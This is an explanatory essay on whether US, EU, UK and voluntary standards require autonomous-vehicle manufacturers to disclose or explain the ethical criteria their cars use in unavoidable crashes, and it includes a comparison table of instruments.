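In its 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, made the most direct official request for openness about ethical choices. It asked manufacturers to submit a letter covering fifteen topics, including ethical considerations. NHTSA described a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that can only proceed by illegally crossing a double line. It also mentioned conflicts between the safety of one car's occupants and the safety of another's.

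NHTSA wanted manufacturers to develop the algorithms for such conflicts transparently, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The policy was only guidance, however, and manufacturers would have sent the letter to the regulator.

A year later, NHTSA replaced the policy with *A Vision for Safety*, which reduced the list to twelve topics and dropped ethics. It encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, which need not mention dilemmas. Later federal guidance has also been voluntary. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes continuing disagreement over how much safety data companies should disclose. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force.

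That may change, since NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought public comment on the UN template. Companies already have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, which applied in 2026 to renew this reporting for three years with lighter requirements. When the reporting began in 2021, companies could ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential, so the public might learn that a crash had happened but not how the company explained it.

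### Voluntary standards and advice

IEEE 7001, which Winfield and colleagues described in draft, comes closest to meeting the demand for explainable criteria. It rates transparency separately for each audience, from 0 (none) to 5. For users, the lower levels involve documentation and training material. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. For accident investigators, the scale runs from recordings of what happened to logs of the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

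A car that answered "what would you do if you had to hit one of two people?" would help make its criterion well known, as long as the answer accurately reflected how the car decides. But the standard is voluntary and doesn't specify what level a car must reach, so a manufacturer could aim for level 4 for investigators and level 1 for the public.

ISO 39003, published in 2023, is a standard on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles. It gives manufacturers guidance on what to consider when they design the decision process, but doesn't recommend particular outcomes. Two manufacturers could both follow it and program opposite choices in the tunnel problem, so it is useful as a checklist but can't be used to judge which choice is right.

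In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published twenty non-binding recommendations on connected and automated vehicles. The group thought that regulating a car's exact behaviour in unavoidable crashes might be impossible. It would accept behaviour that results from distributing risk continuously during all driving, provided this improves road safety and equality between categories of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues later built a planner of this kind. The group also wanted explanations that ordinary people can understand and outcomes that investigators can trace.

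### Where criteria may stay secret

In a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, Sanchi treats explainability as the link between safety, liability and oversight. Under the present rules, approval authorities can examine a car's safety before it goes on sale, but courts deciding liability may have only a log of events, and the public has little information for overseeing either the manufacturer or the authority.

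| Instrument | Must the manufacturer state its criterion? | To whom? | Must a decision be explainable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, as part of its control strategies | Approval authority | Partly, through a log of events |
| UN Regulation No. 185, expected in January 2027 | As far as the safety case covers it | Approval authority | Partly, through safety-relevant data |
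| EU AI Act | No direct duty for vehicles | Nobody | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not under the Act itself | Inspectors can demand information after an incident | Not under the Act itself |
| US policy of 2016, since replaced | Requested, not required | NHTSA | Not required |
| US federal rules in 2026 | No | Nobody | No, although companies must report certain crashes |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Depends on the level chosen | Up to five audiences | At the higher levels |
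| ISO 39003 (voluntary) | No | Nobody | No |
| EU expert group, 2020 (advice) | Recommended openness in general terms | The public | Recommended |

In the EU, a manufacturer may keep its criterion from the public but not from the approval authority. In the United States, no federal safety rule requires it to disclose the criterion in advance, even to the regulator. UK requirements will depend on the detailed rules ministers make under the 2024 Act.

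Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also protect trade secrets, so the claimant might see the car's decision criterion while the public does not. If the car never recorded the harms it predicted, the manufacturer has no such record to disclose.

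The EU rules prohibit manufacturers from giving passengers priority over people outside the car, but allow them to program the car to sacrifice its passengers. Manufacturers must give passengers the information they need for safe operation and information about safety hazards, but they could argue that a rule for rare crashes is neither. A passenger could therefore ride in an approved car every day without knowing that, in a tunnel case, it would drive them into the wall.
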